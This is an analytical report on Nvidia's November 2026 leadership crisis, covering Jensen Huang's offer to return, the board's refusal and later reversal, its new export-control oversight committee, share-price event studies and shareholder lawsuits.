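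The reports may also be less independent of each other than they seem. The Post's source said, "The board is not considering bringing Jensen back." One of Reuters' sources said, "The Nvidia board is not considering bringing Jensen back," according to The Business Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang comeback as campaign for his return grows* (2026). The sentences are so alike that the same person may have spoken to both newsrooms, or several people may have been repeating an agreed line. An agreed line would, however, make the reports a more reliable guide to the board's position, because the directors or their advisers would have chosen the words.

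Editors then worded the claim more or less strongly. "Not considering" describes what the directors were doing that day, while "rules out" in the later Reuters headline suggests that they had made a decision. Kitson (2026) was more careful in *Nvidia board currently has no plans to reappoint Jensen Huang as CEO*, relaying CNBC's report as meaning that a return was not on the agenda for now and that the directors were mainly focused on investigating Huang's conduct. It is unclear whether "for now" came from CNBC's source or from Kitson. This matters because a board that is waiting for the results of an investigation can change its mind when it gets them without going back on its word, as it would have to if it had already ruled him out.

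The Business Times reported that governance experts and some investors thought a return before the investigations ended could expose Nvidia to new risks. US intelligence agencies were still trying to find out what Alice Huang might have passed to Beijing.

The table gives the main claims in order, with what the following day's events did to each.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Source | Claim | Confirmed or denied by 17 November? |
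|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Financial Times, relayed by Deccan Chronicle | People familiar with the matter | Huang is considering a return and has discussed it with confidants | Huang confirmed that he was willing to return |
| 15 November | Financial Times, relayed by Deccan Chronicle | One ally of Huang | Allies are forming a "war room", with Huang's support | Left open |
| By 15 November | Financial Times, relayed by Open Magazine | The board, on the record | Speculation about candidates is "premature" | Jones confirmed that the search was still under way |
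| 16 November | CNBC, relayed by The Korea Times | One person familiar with the matter | The board is not considering bringing Huang back | Jones confirmed it |
| 16 November | The Washington Post, relayed by Raw Story | One person familiar with the board | The same, in a direct quotation | Jones confirmed it |
| 16 November | Reuters, relayed by The Business Times | Three people | The board is not weighing a return | Jones confirmed it |

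### Huang's statement of 17 November

Huang commented publicly on the morning of 17 November, a few hours before Nvidia published its results. *'I own my mistakes'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a written statement that David Faber of CNBC obtained and the channel published in full, while the Straits Times describes a social media post. Huang may well have issued both. According to Constantin, this was his first public comment since he resigned, so he had not publicly denied the Financial Times report in the two days after it appeared.

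He began by apologising, writing "I did not live up to the standards expected of everyone at NVIDIA" and admitting "serious mistakes in my personal life". He told the directors that he deeply regretted the problems he had created for them and promised to cooperate with their investigation. In his email of 8 November, he had apologised to colleagues, directors and shareholders together and said he was staying. He now addressed the directors separately because he needed them to take him back.

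The phrase "personal life" helps Huang, because a mistake in someone's private life may have little to do with how well he runs a company. The "lack of candor" that Jones described to employees the next day, however, is a failing at work. The line about Nvidia's standards is broad enough to cover misleading colleagues, but it is not an admission that he did so.

Huang then described an outpouring of calls for his return from employees, investors, business partners and customers. By 16 November the petition had more than 180,000 signatures, including more than 8,800 from people who signed as current employees and more than 94,000 from people who signed as shareholders, according to The Korea Times. But Raw Story cited a Wall Street Journal report that some people listed as signatories said they had never signed. Taipei 101, Taiwan's tallest building, had also displayed the message "Taiwan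 Loves Jensen".

Huang's offer was conditional. If the board decided that his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company "and America", he wrote, "I would be honored to answer these calls and return as CEO". He presented himself as responding to other people's requests and left the decision to the directors. The mention of America is unusual in a letter about a job. Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so Huang was probably also writing for readers in Washington. He recalled coming to the United States 53 years earlier and called becoming a citizen one of the proudest moments of his life. He had just lost his job over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and these remarks answered doubts about his loyalty without discussing Alice Huang.

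Conditional or not, Huang's offer to return was an attempt to get his job back, rather than only a statement that he would accept it. *Jensen Huang says he'd be "honored" to return as Nvidia CEO* (Scribner, 2026) set the offer beside reports that the board was not currently considering him. Those reports had been circulating for almost a day, so Huang very likely knew of them. If he had merely been available, he could have waited for the directors to call. Instead, he listed his supporters and made a public offer just before an earnings call, where analysts were likely to ask about him. That put pressure on the directors to answer, and Jones turned him down at the start of the call.

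The statement therefore confirms the Financial Times's central claim. It does not establish when Huang began considering a return, whether the "war room" existed, or whether he had approved an approach to the White House. It is also consistent with everything CNBC, the Post and Reuters had reported about the board, because "if the Board of Directors decides" is what one would expect Huang to write if he had not been offered the job.

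### His contacts with investors, directors and Trump

According to Constantin, Huang said that many of the people who wanted him back were still contacting him directly. They probably included investors, since he listed investors among his supporters. But his account doesn't show that he recruited any of them, and the letter that Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner sent to the board isn't evidence that he asked them to write it.

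His dealings with the directors are harder to trace. His public apology shows that he wanted to repair relations with them. He may have made it public because private approaches had failed, or because he wanted employees and shareholders to read it too, but reports from those days do not show which.

The Straits Times described Trump on 17 November as an ally who had spoken with Huang frequently, but it did not date the conversations, which could have taken place at any time in the previous two years. Trump's position did change between 12 November, when he wanted Tim Cook to take over, and 16 November, when he told reporters that he "would not mind" if Huang returned. Huang or his allies may have persuaded him in between. But Trump had also defended Huang when the scandal first broke, before Huang lost his job, and by 16 November he could see how many people had signed the petition. Trump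 and Huang spoke on 22 November, shortly before the reversal, but that was too late to explain the change in Trump's position.

Written messages may not settle the question, because Huang habitually deletes them. Phone records might show when he and Trump spoke, but not who raised the subject of his return.

### How far the reports conflicted

By the evening of 17 November, Huang and Jones had said publicly that Huang wanted his job back and that the directors had no plans to give it to him. Those positions are compatible, and the main factual dispute left is about Huang's role in the lobbying. If the ally was right, Huang was supporting an organised effort to pressure the board at least two days before he apologised to it. If the ally exaggerated, Huang was a popular former chief executive whose friends were acting for him.

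Most of the apparent contradiction came from wording. Landymore's headline described Huang as "trying to seize back control", which is much stronger than considering a return, and the phrase "rules out" was stronger than anything the anonymous sources had said about the board. Together, the two headlines describe a fight that the reporting only partly supports.

The reports about the board have held up less well than the one about Huang because the board changed its position. The sources for CNBC, the Post and Reuters accurately described that position as it stood on 16 November, and Jones confirmed the reports a day after they were published. Within a week the directors had voted unanimously to take Huang back, so readers who had taken the reports as a forecast were wrong.

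## The board's refusal on 17 November

A few hours after Huang made his offer, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, turned it down in a single sentence at the start of the company's quarterly earnings call. He sounded firm but left the board free to change its mind, and the only reason he gave was about why Huang had left.

### The day in order

Nvidia's first announcement that Tuesday was about a new board committee on national security and export controls. It came out before dawn in the United States. *Nvidia’s board sets up an export control committee after Huang’s exit* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported it by 10:27 am in London (5:27 am in New York). Later that morning, Huang offered to return.

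By 1:04 pm in New York, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a new chief executive, according to *Nvidia наняла Heidrick & Struggles для поиска нового гендиректора* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Investors who saw that report had a strong hint of what Jones would say.

Nvidia published its results after the stock market closed. The Straits Times noted that the company mentioned neither Huang's departure nor his possible return. The only sign of the upheaval was Colette Kress's job title, interim CEO. Nvidia quoted her as saying "Our momentum is real" and crediting the "relentless innovation of our people". In earlier quarters, investors would have expected the company to quote Huang.

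On the call that followed, Jones spoke first and then handed over to Kress. The Straits Times had published his refusal by 5:28 pm in New York, which was 6:28 am on Wednesday in Singapore. This time difference is why many Asian reports carry the date 18 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Board Closes the Door on Jensen Huang’s Return as CEO* (2026), for example, is an Associated Press story with an Indian timestamp of 18 November, but its first sentence has Jones speaking on Tuesday, the 17th.

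### The results

Nvidia beat analysts' forecasts on every main measure that Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, compared.

| Measure | Nvidia's figure | Analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, three months to 25 October | $115.84 billion | $109.1 billion |
| Data-centre revenue, same period | $107.6 billion | $101.87 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.68 | $2.48 |
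| Revenue expected in the next quarter | $130 billion | $125.1 billion |

Some reports, including the one in The Straits Times, gave earnings of $2.70 a share against the same forecast of $2.48. Nvidia earned $2.70 under standard US accounting rules and $2.68 after adjusting for items such as the cost of paying employees in shares. Wheatley and AFP both compared the forecast with the adjusted figure, so $2.68 is the better comparison, and it beat the forecast by about 8%.

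Huang ran Nvidia for the whole quarter, which ended four days before the first report of a Chinese spy plot, so the results do not show how the company performs without him. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, made this point and argued that the forecasts were a better test, because Kress raised her outlook for fiscal 2028 after Huang had left.

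They are a better test, but not a very good one. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and the company has already planned its chips up to Feynman, due in 2028. Huang was in charge when Nvidia made most of those arrangements. A company can follow a departed founder's plans for a year or two and still struggle when it needs new ones. Kerravala accepted this too, and thought Nvidia had shown it could carry out its plans without Huang but had not shown who would decide its direction.

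The figures made Jones's task easier. If Nvidia had missed its forecasts or cut its outlook, analysts would have asked whether the board could keep Huang out without harming the company.

### What Jones said about Huang

Jones told analysts that Huang had resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour that was "inconsistent with the company’s code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms", according to Kerravala. Jones then said that the board "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". AFP quotes the same sentence, as does The Express Tribune's *Nvidia board rules out reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), which carried a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu.

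He also said nobody on the call would be "addressing or taking questions" about the circumstances of the resignation or the investigation. According to AFP, he promised to say more when appropriate.

The remark about conduct was the first public reason Nvidia had given for Huang's departure, since neither its press release nor its regulatory filing of 12 November contained one. Jones did not say which behaviour he meant, so analysts could not tell whether the board objected to the affair with Alice Huang, the reported relationship with Kimberly Powell, or both. It was also unclear whether "disclosure" referred to Huang's confession or to the newspaper reports.

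Jones did not accuse Huang of dishonesty on the call, but he cited a "lack of candor" when he spoke to employees the next day. He may have thought staff deserved a fuller account than Wall Street. The lawyers may also have wanted him to keep the accusation out of an investor call, because Nvidia was already facing a lawsuit over what it had told investors about Huang.

Spying was not part of the explanation either. Jones mentioned national security only when describing the job Huang's successor would have to do.

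### What the refusal committed the board to

The word "unanimously" referred to the board's acceptance of the resignation on 11 November. Jones did not say that the directors had voted on Huang's offer or met to discuss it, and they had only a few hours to do so. Several news organisations had reported the day before that the board was not considering his return, so Jones was probably stating a position the directors already held, not one they had reached after reading Huang's apology.

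"Does not intend" describes a present intention. Jones could have said that the board would not reinstate Huang, or that it had considered his offer and rejected it. People usually choose the weaker phrase when they may want to change their minds later, and lawyers often recommend it for that reason. Under US securities law, a statement of intention is normally misleading only if the speaker does not hold it at the time. The reversal six days later therefore does not show that Jones misled investors on 17 November. Investors would need evidence that the directors were already planning to take Huang back, and nothing published so far suggests that they were.

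Many headline writers treated the sentence as final. The Express Tribune wrote "rules out" and Deccan Chronicle wrote "closes the door". The Straits Times more accurately wrote that Nvidia had put the question to rest "for now".

Jones also mentioned only one of the three positions Huang had given up. He did not say whether Huang could return as a director or work for Nvidia as an adviser. This may not have been deliberate, since Jones was answering Huang's offer to return as chief executive. But the board could have given Huang a smaller role without contradicting anything Jones said.

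In practice the sentence restricted the directors very little. They could still appoint any chief executive by majority vote, and did not need shareholders' permission to change their minds. Doing so would mainly damage their credibility, because Jones had spoken publicly for the whole board to the analysts who advise Nvidia's largest investors.

### The search for a permanent chief executive

On 13 November the board was still choosing a search firm, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). Four days later Jones confirmed on the call that the board had retained Heidrick & Struggles, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Retains Heidrick & Struggles to Lead Permanent CEO Search* (2026).

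Such a firm helps directors define the job, lists candidates and approaches them privately. Executives who already have good jobs are often more willing to talk to a recruiter than to a rival's board, because they can learn about the position without publicly applying.

Jones said the board would consider internal and external candidates. That kept the job open to Nvidia executives such as Ian Buck, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted the company to look outside. Jones gave no deadline. He wanted to fill the job quickly, but not before the board had found "exactly the right person". In the meantime, the board had full confidence in Kress, according to Barua in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*.

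His only hint about the kind of person he wanted was about dealing with Washington. Chip technology and national security were changing Nvidia's market, he said, and "Our new CEO will have to navigate those waters very carefully." Huang had been unusually good at part of this, persuading the president to allow H200 sales to China. But he had also been careless, keeping up a secret relationship with an executive whose company US officials were investigating.

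Hiring Heidrick & Struggles is better evidence of the board's intentions than Jones's sentence about Huang. Directors who secretly expected him back within days would have had little reason to start an expensive search and ask other executives to risk their reputations by taking part. This is not conclusive, because the board could end the search at any time and may have signed the contract with the recruiters only a day or two earlier.

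Forlini expected Jones to lead the search, but also asked whether he had helped cause the crisis. Jones had been a director throughout Huang's 33 years in charge, and in that time the board had not prepared an obvious successor. If it had, it might have announced a new permanent chief executive on 17 November instead of a recruitment firm.

### The new committee

The National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee is a permanent committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia gave it oversight of the company's national security policies, its compliance with export controls and the risks in its global trade.

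The committee will meet at least once a quarter, sometimes with managers and sometimes in executive session, without them. It will also hire independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance. It needs their help because its members are a former banker, a lawyer and an engineering professor.

Nora Johnson was a sensible choice to lead it. She joined the board in July 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so she will not have to judge her own oversight of those sales. Neal and Dabiri will have to, because both were directors while Megaspeed was a customer. No director who had served since the 1990s is a member.

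The most important change is that Nvidia's National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team now report directly to the committee, and to Kress on day-to-day work. If a compliance officer suspects that a customer is sending chips to China but a senior executive wants to keep selling to it, the officer can take the matter to directors who do not work for that executive.

Nvidia had no compliance chief when the board hired its investigator, according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). Barua summarised a Financial Times report that in autumn 2025 Huang's daughter Madison, a senior director of product marketing, kept a senior communications executive out of the internal group that prepared Nvidia's answers to questions about Megaspeed. Tim Teter, the general counsel, stayed in the group. Madison had hired the public relations firm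 Heller for the family that spring, and Heller later worked for Nvidia directly.

These claims are about press relations. They suggest that people close to Huang helped decide what Nvidia said about a customer he had personal reasons not to discuss. Barua does not report that any relative of Huang's interfered with export compliance.

The committee supervises Nvidia's conduct from now on, while Joon Kim continues to investigate what has already happened. Reports differ on the scope of his investigation. The Express Tribune said it concerned alleged foreign intelligence links and possible national security concerns. Barua wrote that the board was investigating Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, which could cover sales, inspections and the company's dealings with regulators. Because Jones refused to take questions, investors could not tell which description was right.

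Nvidia said the committee reflected the board's commitment to "enhance its engagement with relevant government stakeholders". CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* linked it to growing scrutiny of the company's sales to some firms in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had announced its tighter rule on renting chips to Chinese customers the day before. Directors who wanted officials in Washington to trust them had good reason to announce new controls quickly, whatever they thought about Huang.

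### The case for refusing that day

Jones never gave a full argument for keeping Huang out. Observers suggested some of the likely reasons, and others follow from the board's position at the time.

| Reason to refuse | Did the board state it? | Other basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's conduct broke company standards | Yes, on the call, to explain his resignation | One of the people lobbying for Huang called an affair with a subordinate "a fireable offense" |
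| He had not been candid | Yes, but only to employees on 18 November | Wired's anonymous sources |
| The investigation was unfinished | No. Jones mentioned it only to decline questions | Governance experts and some investors |
| Congress was about to question him | No | Inferred from the timing |
| His return could lead to more lawsuits | No | Inferred from Delaware law and the existing class action |
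| Candidates might avoid a search that Huang could win | No | Inferred from the search |

The unfinished investigation was probably the best reason to wait. Kim had been at work for only a week, and employees might not have talked to him freely if Huang were their boss again. The directors could also correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken reinstatement, since they could invite Huang back if Kim cleared him in January. If they reinstated Huang in November and Kim then found serious misconduct, they would have to remove him for the second time in a few months.

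The coming questions from Congress are a weaker reason. The chairmen of three House committees announced on 17 November that Huang had voluntarily agreed to an interview on 1 December, and that Teter would follow the next day. Members would question Huang whether or not he worked for Nvidia, but as chief executive he would speak for the company rather than mainly for himself, and a poor performance would do it more damage.

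Legal risk also favoured waiting. Delaware courts rarely overrule a business decision by independent directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly, but shareholders can sue if directors knowingly ignore serious warnings that the company is breaking the law. If the board had reinstated Huang before hearing from Kim, its own investigator, it would have found it harder to show that it had informed itself, especially if Kim later found that Huang had ignored problems at Megaspeed. Directors usually win such suits, but the suits are expensive, and plaintiffs may get to see internal documents.

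The search was another reason to give a clear answer. A chief executive at another company would have hesitated to become a candidate if the popular founder might take the job back. Kress would also have struggled to make decisions if employees thought Huang would soon return and overrule her.

### The case against refusing

The argument about the investigation can also be used against Jones, because directors who did not know enough to bring Huang back arguably did not know enough to exclude him either. They could have said they would not decide about him until Kim had finished. Two investors, Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, had asked for something close to this when they wrote to the board on 13 November and urged directors to keep all their options open.

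Jones could have been more cautious on the call and refused to discuss Huang's offer, as he was already refusing to discuss the resignation and the investigation. That would have frustrated analysts, and the press would have reported that the board was wavering, but the directors would not have had to contradict their chairman six days later.

Huang's supporters also thought the board was underestimating his importance. Elon Musk had warned that Nvidia would lose supply deals that depended on personal agreements with him. Kress answered this indirectly, telling analysts that customers, suppliers and partners were "all 100% behind us" and that leaders from TSMC were visiting Nvidia's offices that week. The visit is mildly reassuring, but few suppliers would tell their customer's new chief that they had doubts about her. Five days was also too short for unwritten promises to break down.

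The president's view was harder to dismiss. Trump had said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned, and directors are entitled to consider that his administration decides which chips Nvidia can export. But on 17 November the administration was divided over Huang's future. Bessent had called for a wholesale cleaning of the company two days earlier, and The Straits Times described a "surprising split". Either decision would annoy one side, and Trump had so far expressed only a mild preference.

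Given what they knew that day, the directors were right not to reinstate Huang. They had weaker grounds for telling investors that they did not intend to reinstate him at all. Certainty would help Kress and the search only if the board kept to its position, and a conditional answer would have protected the investigation just as well.

### First reactions

Nvidia's shares rose in late trading, but the company had just reported much better results than investors expected, so the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the refusal. Analysts on the call asked about the practical consequences. When one raised the risk of losing staff, Kress conceded that "there are diverse opinions" among employees but said they remained committed to their work at Nvidia.

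Kerravala broadly supported the board. He argued that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, which do not disappear when one person leaves. He had held this view before the scandal, and he acknowledged that the company had faced only its first test.

Jones's answer was consistent with the governance experts' warning the day before against a quick return, although he did not cite them.

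The organisers of Stand with Jensen had asked for a public explanation, but Jones gave them only one general remark about conduct and declined to discuss the rest.

In their statement that day, the House chairmen focused more on what Nvidia had sold than on who would run it. They said they looked forward to hearing from Huang and Teter about their roles in "a potential breach of our national security". Teter still worked for Nvidia, so the company could not escape the inquiry by parting with Huang.

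## What the share price did and what it can show

Nvidia's shares fell on every trading day from 12 November, when the company announced Huang's resignation, to 20 November. They rose 31.5% on 23 November, when it announced his return. The rise added $954 billion to Nvidia's market value, a record for any listed US company, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*. These price changes do not support a figure as exact as the one in the title of Hong (2026), *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Nearly half of the fall came before the board opened its investigation, and investors were also reacting to other news on the days that matter most.

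### Prices from October to the end of November

The market values in the table use April's count of 24.2 billion shares. The S&P 500 covers large US companies across industries. The Nasdaq Composite is weighted heavily towards technology, so it is the closer comparison for a chip company.

Some of the closing prices are calculated from published percentage changes. For example, Dow Jones' *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026) implies a close of $162.85 on 13 November after a fall of 2.01%, so the shares must have closed at about $166.19 the day before. Rich's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Up 2.8%* (2026) gives the prices for 5 and 6 November, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) gives the price for 19 November. The index levels come from daily reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, such as *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

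| Date (2026) | Nvidia close | Market value | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | $5.8 trillion | – | – | Record close |
| 30 October | $204.63 | $5.0 trillion | – | – | Day after the Times report |
| 5 November | $181.60 | $4.4 trillion | – | – | Sell-off after the midterm elections |
| 6 November | $186.64 | $4.5 trillion | – | – | Last session before the investigation |
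| 9 November | $178.67 | $4.3 trillion | – | – | First session after Huang's apology |
| 11 November | $173.73 | $4.2 trillion | – | – | Last session before the resignation became public |
| 12 November | $166.19 | $4.0 trillion | 7,592 | 25,366 | Nvidia announces the resignation |
| 13 November | $162.85 | $3.9 trillion | 7,562 | 25,136 | Petition opens |
| 17 November | – | – | 7,341 | 24,328 | Results and refusal, after the close |
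| 18 November | – | – | 7,324 | 24,430 | First session after the refusal |
| 19 November | $145.98 | $3.5 trillion | – | – | |
| 20 November | About $125.50 | $3.0 trillion | 6,910 | 22,618 | Report of an accounting inquiry |
| 23 November | About $165 | $4.0 trillion | 7,237 | 24,090 | Reversal |
| 27 November | About $151 | $3.7 trillion | – | – | |

The last price is derived from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). If the article is right, the shares lost about a third of their 23 November gain within the same week. In early December they were still more than 30% below their peak.

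Huamani and Madhani wrote that the shares rose 33% to $165.57 at the opening bell on 23 November. That implies a previous close of about $124.50 ($165.57 ÷ 1.33), which is 48% below October's record of $239.24. Even after the rise, the opening price was 31% below the record.

The 33% figure is slightly too high. Gulf News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after US government 'input'* (2026) reported that the shares were up 33.2% at $167.16 in early trading, which implies a previous close of $125.50 and an opening rise of 32%. A difference of one dollar a share changes Nvidia's market value by $24 billion.

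A 31.5% rise recovers much less than a 31.5% fall loses, because it starts from a lower price. From $125.50, the shares would have had to rise 91% to return to their record high.

### What happened before the resignation

Nvidia's shares fell by about $114 between 6 October and 20 November. They had fallen $53, or 46% of the total drop, by 6 November, two days before the board opened its investigation. The Times published its first story on 29 October, so the scandal can explain at most the fall on the last two trading days of October.

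Investors had also been questioning whether demand for AI would last, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 5% and Nvidia about 9% on 5 November, after Democratic victories in the midterm elections led investors to expect more regulation of AI.

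By the morning after the resignation, Nvidia had lost about $1.8 trillion in market value since its record close, according to Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026). Only about a tenth of that loss came on the day Nvidia announced the resignation.

### Separating one event from the market

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They take the first trading session in which investors could react, estimate what the share would have done without the news, and subtract that from what it did. The simplest version is:

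abnormal return = the share's return − beta × the market's return

Beta is how much a share usually moves when the market moves 1%. Analysts estimate it from earlier daily prices. Shares in AI chip companies tend to swing more than the market, so the table uses betas of 1 and 2 for Nvidia.

| News | Session | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return, beta of 1 | Abnormal return, beta of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
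| Investigation and apology | 9 November | −4.3% | +2.3% | −6.6% | −8.9% |
| Resignation | 12 November | −4.3% | Fell | – | – |
| Results and refusal | 18 November | Fell | −0.2% | – | – |
| Reversal | 23 November | +31.5% | +4.7% | +26.8% | +22.1% |

The clearest case is 9 November, when Nvidia fell while the market rose. *Nvidia (NVDA) Fell While the Market Rallied* (Kearing, 2026) reports that the shares were down as much as 8.8% during the day. The unadjusted loss was about $190 billion. Adjusted for the market's rise, it was between $300 billion and $400 billion, because Nvidia would normally have risen too.

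Nvidia's fall on 12 November is harder to interpret. The price dropped as much as 14.3%, to $148.80, which briefly took $602 billion off the company's value, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia stock* (2026). (The $801 billion in its headline looks like an error in converting from Korean won.) The shares closed down 4.3%, or about $180 billion. The S&P 500 probably fell sharply too, since Dow Jones (2026) described its drop on 16 November as the third in a row and the biggest since Huang resigned. A 2% fall in the index on 12 November would account for about half of Nvidia's closing loss if the stock's beta were 1, and nearly all of it if its beta were 2.

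Nvidia's shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading on 17 November, but the rise followed both the refusal and the strong results, so it does not show how investors reacted to the refusal alone. Comparing prices from the minutes just before and after Jones spoke would help to separate the two effects. Even that comparison might show little, because investors had probably already acted on the previous day's reports that the board was not considering Huang.

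The rise did not last either. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that Nvidia gave up its early gains on 18 November and closed lower, although the Nasdaq rose 0.4%. Reading the evening's rise as approval of the refusal would mean reading the next day's fall as disapproval, and neither conclusion is safe. Minutes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had strengthened expectations of higher interest rates that day, and the Associated Press's *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026) attributed the swings in AI stocks to doubts about the boom.

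**23 November** has the opposite problem to 9 November, because Nvidia helped to move the market. If it made up about 5% of the S&P 500 by value, its own rise accounted for roughly 1.6 percentage points of the index's 4.7% rise. The news also lifted other companies in the index. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes part of the effect being measured, so the lower estimate of 22% is probably too low.

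### The effect on other companies

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had their biggest one-day gains since April 2025 on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from Nvidia's chips, rose 22%. Dell, which builds servers around those chips, rose more than 20%, and the memory maker Micron rose about 19%. All three do better when customers spend heavily on AI. Nvidia's competitor AMD rose only 6.9%, about the same as the Nasdaq.

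The earlier falls had been just as broad. Between 12 and 20 November the S&P 500 lost 9% and the Nasdaq nearly 11%, and the main indexes entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Kiplinger dated the slump in technology shares to Huang's resignation, but investors were also worried about interest rates and about whether the AI boom was ending. Nvidia lost 24% over the same days. If its beta was 2, the fall in the S&P 500 would account for about 18 percentage points of that, although Nvidia's troubles also contributed to the index's fall.

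### Was Huang worth $1 trillion?

David Miller, the chief investment officer of Catalyst Funds, told Kiplinger that the market's reaction "reflects just how critical Huang is to investor confidence". A good argument for his view is that the shares kept falling after excellent results while the board said it would not take Huang back, then rose as soon as it reinstated him.

The one-day gain could understate Huang's value, because the share price may already have reflected some chance of his return. President Trump had publicly urged Nvidia to rehire him before the board acted. If investors already saw a 30% chance of his return, the gain on 23 November reflected only the remaining 70%, and the full difference in Nvidia's value with and without him would be $954 billion ÷ 0.7, or about $1.4 trillion.

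But the same reasoning should also work for his departure, and it gives a much smaller number there, because the shares lost only about $180 billion on 12 November. If Huang was worth $954 billion, the announcement must have lowered investors' estimate of the chance that he would lead Nvidia in future by only about 19 percentage points. That is possible if they already expected him to go or expected him to come back soon, but it is a small change for the sudden exit of a founder whose directors had declared their confidence in him on 8 November.

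Fear of further investigation explains some of the gap. On 20 November, eight days after Huang's exit became public, the shares fell 14% and Nvidia lost almost $500 billion in market value. MarketWatch reported that the shares fell further that afternoon after Reuters said the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. The same day, in another story that was not about who would run Nvidia, The Times reported that Alice Huang had ties to China's defence industry through family and associates.

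The next trading day's gain was about twice as large as that loss, so up to half of the gain may have been a recovery from Friday's panic. The announcement also came with government assurances about national security and Huang's conduct. These assurances had little to do with his ability, but they may have led investors to conclude that Nvidia was less likely to face penalties or new export restrictions. Investors cannot have thought the danger was over, because Hong listed continuing inquiries by the SEC, the FBI, California's attorney general and congressional committees.

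Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the financial company Nationwide, thought both the fall and the rise were too large. He told Kiplinger that Nvidia "wasn't worth that much less on Friday" and was not suddenly worth 30% more on Monday. He may be right, but investors' mood does not explain why the shares began to rise on the morning Huang came back.

Investors very probably valued Huang's return at hundreds of billions of dollars that day. The $954 billion change in Nvidia's market value reflects everything they learned over that weekend, including that the president was on the company's side.

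### What investors and analysts asked of the board

Investors mostly wanted information. Miller told MarketWatch on 20 November that he wanted more clarity about permanent leadership and the investigations before he would trust a recovery. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that fund managers who had held Nvidia as a safe investment were selling, and that nobody was in a hurry to buy "until we know who the next CEO is". Those demands did not require Huang's return, and a well-regarded outsider might have satisfied them.

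The Korea Daily reported that after the resignation Citigroup and Bernstein lowered their price targets (analysts' estimates of a share's price in about a year) and Oppenheimer withdrew its target. But Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI'* that analysts still saw Nvidia as the clear leader in AI chips.

Sam North, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told Gulf News that "much of the AI trade still rests on one man". He said the board's change of mind raised doubts about its governance and succession planning, and that investors were still waiting for the investigation's findings and for details of Nvidia's compliance safeguards. Jeremy Roberts, of the advisory firm Info-Tech, asked what would happen if Huang had not disclosed everything.

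Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker made the clearest public request from investors in their letter of 13 November, which asked the directors to keep their options open. Large shareholders may have said more in private. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said it would be "impossible to know" how far shareholders or the administration had intervened.

### The shareholder lawsuits

Mark Kistenmacher, a retail investor, sued Nvidia and Huang in California on 9 November, apparently in the case that Rosen Law Firm announced that day. He accuses them of hiding the affair and making false statements about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, according to *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (Chan, 2026). He wants to represent everyone who bought shares between the first Times report and 8 November. Chan dates that report to 9 October, probably a mistake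 for 29 October.

A complaint dated 13 November covers a much longer period, from 19 December 2024 to 12 November 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page by Hagens Berman, a law firm seeking clients among the investors. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to apply to lead the case. In mid-November no court had yet certified a class, which would allow someone to sue on behalf of the whole group (Levine, *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*, 2026).

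The plaintiffs will have to show that the hidden facts mattered to investors. Chan cites the Times as saying that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, which is 1% to 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The plaintiffs will therefore probably rely more on the risk to Nvidia's reputation and its dealings with regulators than on the lost sales.

The plaintiffs will also have to show that the truth caused their losses when it came out. Courts usually consider event studies on this point, and the share price move on 9 November is the plaintiffs' best evidence. The falls in October and on 5 November help them little. Huang's return may reduce what they can recover, because US law caps damages using the average share price over the 90 days after the truth emerges.

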